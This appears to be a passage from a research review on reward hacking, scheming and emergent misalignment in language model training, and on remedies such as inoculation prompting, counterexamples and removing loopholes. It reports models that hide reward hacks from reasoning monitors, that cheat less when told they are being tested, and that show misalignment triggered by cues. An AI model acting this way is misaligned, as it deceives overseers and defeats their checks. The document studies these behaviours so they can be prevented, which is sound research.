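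It is hard to know which situation applies, or how strong a real proxy is. In a toy task, researchers choose the proxy's strength, r. To measure r for a real proxy such as "looks right to the rater", they would have to find the answers that look right but are wrong, which are the ones raters miss.

The best case against the argument is that networks in the Boolean tasks and many image classifiers learned the core feature despite the shortcut when their training data included examples where it failed. Carlsmith describes a similar pressure on goals. Before a model understands that it is in training, training penalizes a bad goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward, and developers can deliberately create more situations where it does.

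A schemer would remove that pressure by behaving well whenever it is in training. Its goal would then resemble a shortcut with r = 1, and image networks trained from scratch with such a shortcut sometimes failed to learn the better feature. This is only an analogy, since those networks could not reason about their own training.

Training can also replace a rule that makes no errors, as it does in grokking, if another rule also makes none and needs smaller weights. It is unclear whether this favours the intended behaviour. Many goals would motivate scheming, so training could pick an especially simple one. Carlsmith expects this simplicity to be only a small advantage, because any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do outweighs that advantage.

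Results from small networks are mixed on whether the final model keeps what it learned early. A single pass through new data removed most of one early advantage, but BERT models never recovered from a badly timed change. In language models, earlier training can alter what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

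Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can also make an exploit spread beyond the prompt it was learned under. They first trained a model, without any reward hacking, to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt just as it did with no special prompt. They then taught it to reward hack under the playful prompt. The model hacked as often under other prompts as under the playful one, whereas a model that skipped the first stage hacked 18.5 percentage points more often under the playful prompt.

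### Alignment training that teaches a narrow rule

Alignment training can also have an easy partial solution. If every example shows an assistant declining the same kind of temptation, a model can fit the data by learning a rule that covers only that kind.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, encountered this problem at Anthropic. Their three tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different data and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests.

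| Further training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation achieved little. Adding reasons achieved much more, but training on dilemmas like those in the test still didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, so a rule about how to act in the test scenario would not help. This data did better on an older version of the audits, with only 3 million tokens compared with about 85 million in the large set of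 dilemmas.

These results fit the idea that a narrow rule was enough to fit the first data sets, but they don't establish it, because the data sets also differ in quality. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewriting step, in which Claude revised each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which in the best case cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This is some evidence of helpful path dependence, although the later stage also rewarded good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that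 encourages it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find exploits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by no longer mentioning them, which loses it no reward on the task.

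The model moved towards hacking without mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% matches the overall growth in hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

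In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training doesn't penalize its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports reinforcement learning runs on open models. In the runs with a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem.

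### When an exploit spreads

A model that learns one exploit may misbehave in other settings too. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models learned to hack on tasks where hacking did only minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When models were trained only on tasks without oversight, the rate of successful hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so these figures may overstate how much hacking would generalise to other kinds of task.

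Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in realistic reinforcement learning can cause it. The experiments on open models reproduced only part of that result. The models hacked consistently and showed severe misalignment in some tests, but the rates of misalignment were neither high nor consistent across tests.

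### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting aims to stop a behaviour from spreading without removing it from the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then tested the model without that instruction.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

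The method probably works by using gradient starvation deliberately. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. Including the instruction during training reduces the error that drives learning from 0.99 to 0.01, so training barely changes the model's general tendency to write Spanish. Tan and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They found that instructions resembling a working one had no effect if they did not describe the unwanted behaviour. They also found that instructions that depend on a made-up fact, such as that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, worked only after the model had learned the fact.

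Kutasov and colleagues mention the converse result that training on well-behaved answers was more effective when an instruction to be ruthless came before them, presumably because the instruction made good behaviour more surprising.

Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, including insecure code and reward hacking. But the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. This kind of inoculation therefore limits the damage from an exploit, but it doesn't give a designer a model that does the task honestly.

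Some of the misalignment may also remain but appear only when a cue is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies for emergent misalignment with ordinary questions, then with the same questions altered to resemble the training data. The cue was a request to format the answer as Python code for the first three rows below, and a remark about preparing a class for the last.

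| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats (GPT-4.1) | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |

Inoculated models had the same weakness. The original instruction could bring out misaligned answers, and so could harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the repeated inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when it had been trained on another model's text and 11.6% when it had been trained on its own. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so the problem may be smaller there, but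 Dubiński and colleagues tested only supervised training.

A model can use signs that it is being tested as a cue for whether to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the statement and 53% with it. This result is tentative and comes from one environment, but if it holds more generally, developers can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a recognizable test has lost the exploit.

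### Removing the shortcut

When designers know or suspect that a proxy is available, removing it is the option with the best evidence, at least where the intended behaviour doesn't build on it. In Wu and Tang's experiments, models trained without the loophole solved several times as many new programming problems as models trained with it.

The toy results conflict on whether removing an easy rule is safe, probably because only some easy rules share inputs or intermediate results with the target. Tampering with a test has little in common with writing a correct program, so closing that loophole should do little harm to learning. It is harder to judge whether to remove partial credit for a program that compiles, because a program has to compile before it can work. Shang and colleagues found that half credit had mixed effects in their instruction-following experiment.

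Removal also requires finding every loophole, because a model can move its exploits to any that stay open.

### Adding counterexamples

Designers can use counterexamples without removing the cue, but the counterexamples have to contradict the proxy in the situations where the model uses it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. The safe recipes made the models look harmless on ordinary questions, but no example contradicted the rule "harmful if it involves fish". With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The insecure-code mixtures also lacked counterexamples to the proxy, because the good examples were chats and all of the code was insecure.

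Counterexamples also help less when a network can memorize them. Training on examples beyond the network's capacity can strengthen the easy rule, as it did in the graph-connectivity task.

Variety seems to help alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to training conversations about harmful requests and made the system prompts more varied. The models improved faster on the dilemma tests, even though the tools were never useful for the request. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes widening the data further, with examples about evading human control or about how a model should think of its own goals. It also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. The effect of adding counterexamples while changing only r is known for small networks, but none of the large-model experiments here varied r alone.

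### Making honest success reachable first

An exploit spreads more easily when attempts to solve the task as intended rarely earn reward, so designers could start from a model that already succeeds fairly often. The evidence is mixed. Easier problems kept one of Wu and Tang's two models from adopting the exploit but not the other, and in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, ordering problems from easy to hard could make the exploit appear earlier.

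Both findings make sense if the success rate matters throughout training, not only at the start. A high early rate doesn't protect a model indefinitely, since Beigi and colleagues' model shifted to exploits after learning to solve the tasks honestly. Honest success therefore delays exploits, which leaves time to find and close the loophole.

A cleaner test would take one large model, vary only its initial skill at the task, and leave the same loophole open throughout. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help interpret the result.

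### Briefly suppressing an early strategy

Little evidence supports suppressing a proxy and then allowing it again. In BERT, this produced at most a tiny, temporary gain, and it did lasting harm when badly timed. In the closest experiment on a larger model, Beigi and colleagues temporarily switched to complete tests, and the exploits quickly came back afterwards.

Temporary suppression therefore makes sense only if something else will have changed by the time it ends, such as the reward or the model's ability to do the task. Nobody has shown when to start or end suppression in a large language model. Suppressing the strategy at the wrong time might do more harm than leaving it alone.

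### Correcting the model afterwards

Correcting a model later works well when it has already learned the better behaviour and training only has to restore that behaviour's influence. This was true of many image classifiers whose last layer was retrained, and of the programming model of Beigi and colleagues.

Training the models that had learned to write insecure code on 10,000 good chats afterwards left far less hidden misalignment than mixing good chats in from the start. With the cue, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% for the 20% mixture. The two experiments may have used different amounts of data, so the order of training is not the only possible cause. The corrected model still kept some of the misaligned behaviour while passing the standard test, which a developer would normally use to decide whether the correction had worked.

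The correction experiment that matters most for the four-step argument is missing. Researchers would train a large model until it used an exploit almost every time, close the loophole, and compare its eventual honest performance with that of a copy trained without the loophole. If the first model caught up, the exploit had only delayed the better behaviour. Beigi and colleagues came closest, but they made the switch much earlier and had no such copy.
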